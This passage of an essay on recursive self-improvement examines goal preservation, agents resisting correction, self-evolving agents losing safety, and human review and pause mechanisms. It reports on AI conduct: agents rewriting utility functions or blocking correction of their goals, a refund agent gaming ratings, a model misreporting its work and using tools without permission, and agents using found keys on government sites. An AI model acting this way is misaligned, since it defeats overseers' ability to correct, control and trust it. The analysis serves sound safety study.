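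- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present function, but predicts that its later self will act on the new one.

In symbols, the values of an action at time $t$ are

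$$\begin{aligned} Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= E\left[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\right] \\ Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= E\left[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\,\right] \\ Q^{\text{realistic}} &= E\left[\,u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\right] \end{aligned}$$

Here $u_t$ is the present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ is the next one. The agent's present policy (its way of choosing actions) is $\pi$, and its policy after the change is $\pi_{t+1}$. $V$ is the value of everything that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

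Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose the agent has ten games left. It would win six of them if it kept its goal, and one if it stopped caring about chess. Leaving out $\gamma$, the three agents score the two options as follows:

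| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent switches to the new function and then gets a perfect score however badly it plays. It could become hard to stop, because its only remaining reasons to act might be to survive and to keep anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent gives switching and not switching the same score, so it might switch by accident.

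Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. If a new policy would act worse than the old one in some situation that might arise, adopting it would lower the expected utility, so an optimal agent rejects it. Any policy the agent does adopt is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its goal if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem holds without that condition, however the agent breaks ties.

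The theorem assumes an idealised agent that knows exactly what each modification will do and always finds the best action. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since these agents are defined as judging the real consequences by their original goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic agent wouldn't rewrite its utility function to count every game as a win, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

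### A mistaken goal gets the same protection

Under the theorem, the agent preserves whatever goal it starts with. Suppose the owners of a coding agent wanted it to care about good software, but training gave it the goal of passing tests. A realistic agent would build successors that also aim to pass tests, and it would resist attempts to correct the mistake. Omohundro expects an agent to resist even a mild change. In his example, a chess robot would object to being made to play checkers as well, because it would play less chess.

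A realistic agent might also stop itself from learning what people want. Suppose a coding agent values only speed, and its owners plan to teach it to value maintainability too. The lesson would make its future software slower and bring no benefit by its current goal, so the agent has a reason to turn off its learning. This problem arises only if learning changes the goal itself. If the agent's goal were to do what its owners want, the lesson would change only its beliefs about what they want.

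Goal preservation therefore supports premise 6 but makes failures of premises 4 and 5 more serious. If people got the measure or the training wrong, they would rather have an agent that can lose its goal, or at least one that lets them replace it.

### Whether a system can trust its successor

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do, but it can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because then it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a paper introduced in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The agent can still reason about its successor in general terms, for instance by establishing that the successor will act only after proving that the action serves the goal.

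Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that even this is surprisingly difficult. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action achieves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. To approve the successor, it would like to reason as follows:

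1. The successor will act only if $T$ proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can't prove step 2. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness results, states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

where $\Box P$ means that $T$ proves $P$. So $T$ can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. If $T$ could do this for every statement, it could do it for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It may be able to approve one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason with less than the one before, which is the opposite of what an intelligence explosion needs.

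Yudkowsky and Herreshoff demand a proof because, as with the 61% figure, any independent chance of failure at each step builds up over many steps, while a proof is as reliable as its axioms however often the agent uses them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also think that an average score on test problems is unsuitable for approving a change that could alter how the system represents its goal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical methods that avoid the obstacle for agents that reason with certainty, and they extend these methods to environments the agent only partly knows. But their extension to probabilities is very crude, and they leave open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it is uncertain. Unlike the validity of a proof, a probability can change as the agent learns more.

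*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then has to approve only one conclusion at a time, which is easier than approving in advance every judgement the successor might make. For a machine that edits its own code, this could mean barring it from changing some parts of that code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and offers two new logics that avoid this.

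Commenters on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft doubted that the work would matter in practice. One thought AI could be designed in so many ways that work on a single model would almost certainly prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that researchers have to start somewhere, and that if they couldn't even describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, they would be confused about chess. Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

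The obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, but it doesn't show that goals will drift. If an agent could reduce the risk of drift to 0.01% per generation, its goal would have a 99.5% chance of surviving 49 generations. But it is hard to know that the risk is so low. To be 95% confident of this from tests alone, somebody would have to run about 30,000 of them without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the successor will face.

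### An AI with its own control problem

If an AI can't be sure how its successor will behave, it may have a reason not to build one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) explores this idea with an economic model of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, in an economy where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts with no power. If making itself more powerful used few enough resources, it would eventually take all the resources in the economy.

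Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem with the specialist that people have with the paperclip AI:

1. The specialist wants power, while the paperclip AI wants paperclips.
2. The specialist has a use for more resources than the paperclip AI holds.
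3. The specialist will become the stronger of the two.
4. It will therefore take everything and return nothing, so there will be no paperclips.
5. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on.

The AI would still switch on a research specialist, because it could withhold resources from one that had no power. The research specialist would also refuse to switch on a power specialist, because it could not withhold resources from one. The resulting AI would become better at research but get its resources only by trading with people.

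Step 4 seems too strong. Suppose the AI could make 1,000 paperclips by trading, or a million using resources that an obedient specialist seized for it. An AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips should then build the specialist if the chance that it obeys is above one in 1,000. Gans considers whether the AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over resources, but argues that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it would keep gathering power in case somebody needed more. That is a good reason to expect conflict, but it hardly justifies putting the chance of obedience below one in 1,000.

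The assumption about specialists is also doubtful. AI companies often use copies of one general model in different roles, and a copy presumably has much the same goals as the original. Gans accepts that the danger would return if an AI could improve as a single entity and commit its later self to its original goal, but he leaves open whether an AI could do this.

Gans's safeguard works best when premise 6 is false, because an AI that can reliably pass on its goal has little to fear from a more powerful successor. The safeguard would also hold back an AI with a good goal. It offers no protection against people who build a power specialist on purpose, or against an AI like the ignorant agent, which wouldn't foresee the problem.

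### How values get lost between generations

Chalmers points out that values can disappear even if every AI tries to pass them on. Other values may take priority in a crisis, for example if an AI can prevent a disaster only by building a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. Building or improving a system can also have unforeseen effects. The loss may look small at first, but if later systems still value scientific progress and are neutral about human existence, Chalmers doesn't expect people to survive in the long run.

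One response is to design an AI so that people can prove that it and all its successors will keep certain harmless values. Chalmers regards this as an ideal but thinks it optimistic to expect the first very intelligent systems to arise that way. He also describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first systems are strongly averse to creating further systems. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to build the next. This would probably help, but it requires at least one value, the reluctance to build successors, to take hold properly each time.

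Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, hopes to avoid the need for a goal that never decays. Before each round of self-improvement, the AI would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach, so that it never got far ahead of people. But the AI would have to keep this requirement through every round, and self-modification could remove it. An AI that dropped it could improve much faster, since editing software is far easier than improving a brain.

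### Hume, Kant and changes of mind

A later system might also give up its goal deliberately because it had come to think the goal was bad. Whether this is likely depends on whether reason constrains values, which philosophers have long disputed. On the view that Chalmers attributes to David Hume, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

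Suppose a company builds a self-improving AI to make a game as addictive as possible. If Hume is right, the AI could become superintelligent and still care only about that. People's choice of goal could last indefinitely, but greater intelligence would never correct a bad choice. If Kant is right, a sufficiently intelligent version might reject the goal as irrational. People would have less control over later versions, though they might be better off, because a "morality explosion" would accompany the intelligence explosion. But the AI might also reject goals its owners still considered reasonable.

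Even if Kant was right that rationality leads to morality, a self-improving AI might not become more moral as it becomes more intelligent. Chalmers notes that an intelligent system may not be rational, and that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Intelligence could also influence values without making them more moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that intelligence doesn't determine values, but he isn't certain. The fine-tuning experiments give Hume some support, because capable models took on a nasty character after training on a few thousand bad examples. But those models are far from fully rational, so the experiments can't refute a claim about fully rational beings.

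Both views treat a change of values as something that reasoning does or doesn't cause. In a language model, the cause may simply be training. Chalmers observes that discussions of AI usually assume a design that separates goals from reasoning, and that not every AI has to be built this way. A language model doesn't store its goals separately. The same parameters produce its skills and its values, so training that improves a skill can change a value without any reasoning about that value.

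### What happens when agents change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens to an agent's safety as it improves itself. They looked at four things an agent can change: its underlying model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). They use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise during this process without anyone attacking the agent or training it on bad examples.

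In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. All the versions tested became less safe. Over 200 steps of training, with checks every ten steps, the model's safety on a standard set of harmful requests declined gradually, though the problems it had set itself contained nothing obviously harmful. SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer, avoided phishing websites and refused harmful instructions before its self-training but did neither afterwards.

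Agents can also become less safe while the underlying model stays the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent, writes down strategies from its past attempts and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues let it do this for three rounds on SWE-bench, then asked it to write harmful programs. They ran the same test on AFlow after it had spent 20 rounds improving its workflow for ordinary programming problems.

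| Response to requests for harmful code | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's harmless-looking new workflow produced three answers independently and then picked the best. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, so it chose working malicious software over a harmless imitation. Instructing AFlow to pay attention to safety when choosing helped, as did instructing SE-Agent to treat its stored strategies as references and make its own decisions, but neither instruction came close to undoing the damage. A short round of safety training raised an Absolute-Zero model's safety score only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%.

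An agent's behaviour can change suddenly as it accumulates memories. In a simulated customer service job, an agent remained stable for many rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60, its behaviour had collapsed. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of past experiences by hand and gave them to seven leading models. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then followed the pattern that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. In one case, an agent recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without the memories, none of the models did anything like this. The researchers designed the experiences to be misleading, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

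The results on tools are less relevant to premise 6. Agents wrote a tool with a security flaw or used a sound tool unsafely on a later task in an average of 65.5% of cases. They also almost never noticed malicious code hidden in software from the internet. But Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with ones that hadn't built up a set of tools, so the failures may have been there from the start.

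In most of these experiments, the agents kept working towards the target. SE-Agent was still trying to solve programming tasks, and AFlow got better at them. But the agents lost the reluctance to do harm that they had learned in earlier training and that the new measure didn't count. The refund agent is a clearer failure of premise 6, because it went from serving the business to collecting ratings.

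### Losing the ability to learn

Self-modification could also leave a system's behaviour unchanged for now but make it harder to teach. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines this possibility mathematically. It focuses on the capacity of the models that an agent can turn itself into, which is roughly the number of examples a family of models can fit whatever the right answers are. If a model can store any 1,000 answers, getting those 1,000 right is no evidence that it will get the next one right.

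In the standard theory, if a family of models has capacity $d$ and sees $n$ examples, the gap between its error on those examples and its error on new ones is at most about

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

If an agent has a capacity of 100 and its owners give it 10,000 corrections, its error on new cases should be within about 0.1 of its error on the corrections. If the agent then expands its capacity to 10,000, the limit on that gap rises to about 1, so the same corrections no longer guarantee anything about its error on new cases.

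Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite number of examples if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of all the models it can reach. Without such a limit, changes that each look worthwhile to the agent can make a learnable task unlearnable. They propose accepting a change only if it improves the agent's results on data set aside for checking and keeps capacity below a fixed cap.

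The theorem is about worst-case guarantees. Large neural networks have very high capacity and still do well on new examples, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. The proof also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, but a self-modifying agent often affects the data it sees next.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to safety. It notes that people's ratings, written principles and tests for dangerous behaviour all work by teaching or controlling the system, so they stop having an effect if an agent's changes harden it against further updates. The paper therefore argues that developers should check whether an agent can still learn from correction as well as whether it behaves well. This agent would have become hard to teach as a side effect of pursuing a better score, whereas a realistic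 agent might block correction deliberately to protect its goal.

### How far present systems resemble the theory

Current systems are much less able to examine themselves than the agents in these theorems. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that complete self-improvement requires a system to have an adequate description of itself, simulate how it works and choose changes on that basis. They find that language models meet these requirements only partially.

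According to the review, almost all current systems rely on outside tests to improve, and they do so within a framework that people designed. Models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often stop improving after a few rounds or get worse. People therefore do much to keep the target in place by holding the tests, and often the underlying model, fixed. This offers some protection, but SE-Agent and AFlow both lost much of their caution even though their underlying models stayed the same.

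These systems most resemble the ignorant agent, one of three that Everitt and colleagues describe. SE-Agent wrote itself strategies for fixing software without working out how they would affect its response to a request for malware. If later systems get better at predicting the effects of their own changes, they may make fewer such mistakes. But they could also predict how an edit their owners want to make would change their goals.

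## Whether people can correct the target in time

Premise 7 is that people can check the target and change it in time. How long they have depends on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the self-improvement loop takes. A company that needs six months to build each model can spend a month debating the next one. If it needed only a week, it would build four more models during that month.

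### Growth that leaves no time

People would have the least time if ability grew to infinity by a certain date. Some economic models of an intelligence explosion predict this. They treat improvement as continuous, at a rate that depends on the current level of ability $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

When $r$ is greater than 1, $A$ reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if $k = 1$, $r = 2$ and ability starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one year. Ord objects that real loops aren't continuous, since an AI can't help with research until somebody has built it. If the same rule applies in yearly steps, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is always finite.

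Ord therefore tracks the length of each loop separately from the gain it brings. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the $n$th loop and $\Delta A_n$ the ability it adds. He proves that ability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first condition means that the loops shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit in before some date. The second means that the gains add up without limit. Both conditions must hold. Even very large gains won't reach infinity by any date if the lo
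times add up without limit. Small, shrinking gains can be enough when the total time is finite, as long as they still add up without limit.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. Whenever they double the speed, they also double their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 24 months, the total time is

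$$24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 48 \text{ months}$$

and infinitely many loops are complete by month 48. Now suppose the loops take 24, 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and 4 months, with the $n$th taking $24/n$. They still get shorter and shorter, but only six are complete by month 60, and the total time has no limit, so ability never becomes infinite.

Ord takes the model's prediction of infinite capability as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before the predicted date. He also thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign the software around its own model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

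### What a month of review buys

In Solomonoff's model, a review helps people correct the target only if the next loop has to wait for it. The fifth loop ends after 46.5 months. If somebody then began a two-month study of the resulting system, every later system would exist before the study was finished.

If people make every loop after the fifth last a full month, so that they have time to examine the result, 13 more loops finish by month 60, for a total of 18. That gives people 13 chances to find and correct a fault. (If the month of review is added to the time the work takes, the total is 17 loops.) A minimum of one hour per loop would also rule out infinite growth mathematically, but nobody could check much in an hour.

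The computers still speed up very quickly, from 32 times their starting speed when the reviews begin to about 262,000 times by month 60. The reviewers have one month for each system throughout, although the AI researchers whose work they are checking become about 8,000 times faster over that period.

Even if each loop takes a fixed month, growth can be faster than exponential if the percentage gain increases from one loop to the next. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If this pattern continued for 13 months, the measure would rise about 700-fold. It would rise 3.6-fold over the first five reviews and 40-fold over the last five. A limit on the gain per month, which Ord lists among the possible restrictions, would address this more directly. But people would need a measure of ability they could trust, which brings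 back the problems with premise 4.

Ord also warns against relying on progress staying finite. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety research and decisions inside companies might not speed up nearly as much, and people would have less chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones replaced them.

### Human review as the bottleneck

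Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. This has already happened to some extent at the company, where reviewing code became a new constraint as staff produced more of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole.

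As AI gets faster at its share of the work, a company gains more by skipping human review, even if the review takes no longer than before. Suppose one loop takes 30 days, with AI systems working for 27 days and people spending three on review. A rival that skipped the review would save 10% of the time and complete ten loops for every nine completed by a company that kept it. If AI then became 100 times as fast at its share, the loop would take 3.27 days, and review would account for 92% of it. The rival could then complete about twelve loops for every one completed by the company that kept the review.

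One response is to have AI do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now checks proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful because engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. A badly chosen target is also harder to recognise than a bug, and copies of one model may all miss the same fault.

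Some delays may be impossible to remove, which would reduce the pressure on reviewers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a huge population of AI researchers can't all be useful at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and researchers have to divide up the work and combine what they find. For example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

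If ten of the 27 days in the example above were an experiment that nobody could shorten, the faster loop would take about 13 days. Dropping the review would then speed up the loop by only about 30%, and people could do part of their checking while the experiment ran. But Trammell doesn't claim that such delays will last. Better tools let more researchers work in parallel, and if these tools improve fast enough, he expects the same explosion as before. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may be slower or not happen. He says that researchers have barely studied which is likely.

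### Systems that won't build their successors

Chalmers's cautious intelligence explosion, in which the first systems are averse to creating successors, builds the delay into the AI. Its main advantage over an ordinary review is that the self-improvement loop stops until people decide to continue it. If a company merely has the power to interrupt its AI, the loop continues while managers are undecided or unaware of a fault. Each generation of a cautious system also takes at least as long as people take to decide.

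The aversion also needs a clear scope. An AI that refused to design a complete successor might still speed up the code that trains one or suggest better data. If it refused these tasks too, the company would lose most of the help it now gets. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising. A company that wanted a cautious explosion would have to decide which of these tasks count as building a successor, and be willing to do them more slowly.

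### Keeping researchers in the loop

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want people to stay in the loop as researchers as well as inspectors. They work at Meta, and their argument for what they call co-improvement goes roughly like this:

1. AI skills improve most when developers aim at them, as they have with coding.
2. Developers could aim at skill in doing research with people, such as choosing problems, creating benchmarks, planning experiments and analysing failures together.
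3. People and AI systems are currently good at quite different things, so a team of both will find major new methods sooner than AI alone.
4. People who take part in every step understand more of what is happening and have more chances to change direction.
5. Co-improvement is therefore both faster and safer than trying to remove people from the loop.

The proposal partly involves choosing which skill to improve. A company that trained its models to explain experiments and discuss goals with researchers might get systems that are easier to correct later. This would be a rare case where the choice of target directly supports premise 7.

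The claim about speed is less secure, because Weston and Foerster offer no experiment comparing the two approaches and expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. People can still contribute for now, since the TASTE test found experienced researchers better than models at judging research proposals. But if people's contribution eventually slows the work down, step 3 fails and only step 4 is left. A company would then have to accept slower progress for the sake of safety, the trade-off the argument was meant to avoid.

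Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. People would have had more influence on how that system came about and might understand it better, but they would still need a way to correct it afterwards.

Others are more willing to let people step back. Weston and Foerster discuss a proposal for an "era of experience", in which AI systems learn mainly by acting on their own, including by running scientific experiments. Its supporters concede that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene and requires a lot of trust. Weston and Foerster also quote someone who expects AI to colonise the galaxy with little role for humans, and who thinks people should be proud to have been part of the process. Someone with that view might not consider it a failure if people lost the ability to correct the target.

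### Where to draw the line

People could agree on thresholds at which a company must add safeguards, slow down or stop, instead of reviewing every loop equally closely. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project on this with an initial grant of $875,000. It says nobody has agreed on which signs of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the project, discusses how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

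Such a line is hard to draw because the term has no settled meaning. Fortune reports that some companies count any feedback from AI into improving models. By that definition, every leading company crossed the line some time ago. If only a fully autonomous process counts, a company could let AI do nearly all the work and stay below the line by having a person approve each result.

A threshold could instead depend on something measurable, such as the share of research that AI leads (Anthropic's figure is 26%), though companies would have to count it the same way. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would show how often people have a chance to step in, and shrinking generation times would be a warning even if benchmark scores looked normal.

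No such figure can show for certain whether an explosion has begun. In the two series above, the loops took 24, 12 and 6 months or 24, 12 and 8 months. The series differ by only two months after three loops, yet the first leads to infinite growth by month 48 and the second never does. Ord proves more generally that, without strong assumptions, no measurements over a limited period can settle whether growth becomes infinite, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. A regulator who waited for proof would therefore wait too long, but acting on early signs would sometimes mean stopping a harmless process.

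Anthropic adds that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides whether the conditions have been met. The rule for ending a pause seems the hardest to write when the fault is in the target. A company can show that it has repaired a leaking test environment, but it is much harder to show that a model no longer has a goal that nobody knew how to measure.

### The cost of going first

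All of these methods can slow down whoever adopts them, and a slower company may lose its lead to a less careful one. Donald Trump makes a similar argument about countries. He told reporters in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because others wanted to stop American progress while it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Earlier that week, though, he and Xi Jinping had agreed to share information on AI dangers.

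Weston and Foerster reply that co-improvement isn't slower, which may be true for now. OpenAI makes a different argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), where Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, writes that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions don't trust the technology enough to use it. The need for trust gives companies a commercial reason to be careful about faults that customers would notice, but much less reason to correct a target whose bad effects fall on other people or appear years later.

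Anthropic largely accepts the objection. It says a company can pause on its own immediately, but that this would mostly change which company is ahead. A meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and Anthropic notes that past arms-control systems took decades to build.

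Verification is enough only if every company prefers a joint slowdown to a secret lead. In that case, each company hesitates to slow down mainly because it fears the others won't, and inspections remove that fear. If even one company would rather have the lead, it will look for ways around the inspections, so the agreement also needs penalties. Anthropic says it would prefer a joint slowdown, but it also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

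People also disagree about whether anyone needs to stop. Fortune quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries that the process speeds up as AI does more of it. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that researchers have used earlier models to help build later ones for years, and that attempts to have AI improve new systems have brought minor gains without big creative leaps.

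Thickstun is right that the loop isn't new, but Anthropic's figures show that AI's share of the work has changed a lot. OpenAI's position is between Thickstun's and Anthropic's. Lehane writes that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody at OpenAI should pursue it until it can be done safely. The company still wants automated researchers that work under human supervision, and it hopes to use each generation to make the next one easier to control.

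### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, people stopped one generation of a leading model when OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

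According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The persistence and the unauthorised behaviour may well be connected, because a model that learns to keep going past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. If so, OpenAI got a disposition it didn't want along with the skill it did, and noticed only because it tested for the disposition separately.

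This is evidence for premise 7. OpenAI tested for something other than the target skill and, because of a bad result, gave up a planned product in a very competitive market. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it gave up only an upgrade to a very recent product. Holding back a model that was the company's only way to catch up with a rival would have been harder.

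The tests can't reveal faults they weren't designed to detect. This makes the dishonesty worrying, because reviewers rely partly on a model's own account of its work. The reviewers caught a model that misreported its actions often enough to do badly on a test. A model that did so rarely, or only when it recognised that it wasn't being tested, might have passed.

Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily stop the loop. OpenAI told the Journal that it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The card covers the new model's capabilities for AI self-improvement and includes a test called "Blocker Deception". The company thus had about seven weeks to use what it had learned, but people may not have that long if the loops get shorter.

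Whether a company may use a model internally matters more for self-improvement than whether it may release the model to customers, because a model used internally can help build the next one. Lehane says that OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use, and that it monitors the model's complete records of work, including its written reasoning. A check at that point can interrupt the self-improvement loop, which a decision about customers can't do.

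OpenAI has also paused training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a security test. Condon describes a second pause in late September, when OpenAI was reviewing cases of its agents exceeding their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. So people at a leading company can stop training temporarily. But both pauses followed incidents that outsiders could also see, and a target that was slowly going wrong might never cause such an incident.

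### Who the people are

Although the argument is about what "people" can choose and correct, a few companies make most of these decisions in practice. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that leading AI companies had largely defined the risk thresholds for their own models. More than a year later, Lehane conceded that these companies still largely set their own rules.

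Competition also limits what the companies can choose. An executive may want a model that is honest, cautious and good at explaining itself, but customers and investors can compare coding scores much more easily than those qualities. If one company raises its score by training only for coding, the others have a reason to do the same. They might all end up with a target that none of them would have picked alone but that each would have found hard to avoid.

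Most people affected by what an AI is trained to do have no part in choosing it. Condon describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the US Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. Other agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Neither agency had chosen what these agents trained for, and both could only check for damage afterwards.

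OpenAI proposes giving outsiders a larger role. Lehane calls for compulsory national safety rules, independent assessments and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. If a company's model bypasses someone's security without permission and reaches protected systems or confidential information, he also wants the company to notify them. Anthropic likewise says people outside AI companies should help decide what to do about recursive self-improvement.

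These proposals would mainly give outsiders a say over when a company must stop, and much less influence over what it aims for while it continues. A regulator could block a dangerous coding agent but would have no obvious power to make the company work on medical research instead. The proposals also come from companies the rules would affect, and Lehane wants the strictest requirements to apply only to the few developers with the most capable systems, a group that would include OpenAI.

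Even in a fair process, a legislature may need a year to agree on a standard, and a court may need longer to decide whether a company broke it. If each generation takes several months, a law could still affect the next few models. In the example with month-long loops, twelve generations would pass in the year it took to write the law. Lawmakers could avoid this delay only by settling who may stop the loop, and on what grounds, before they know which fault they will need to correct.
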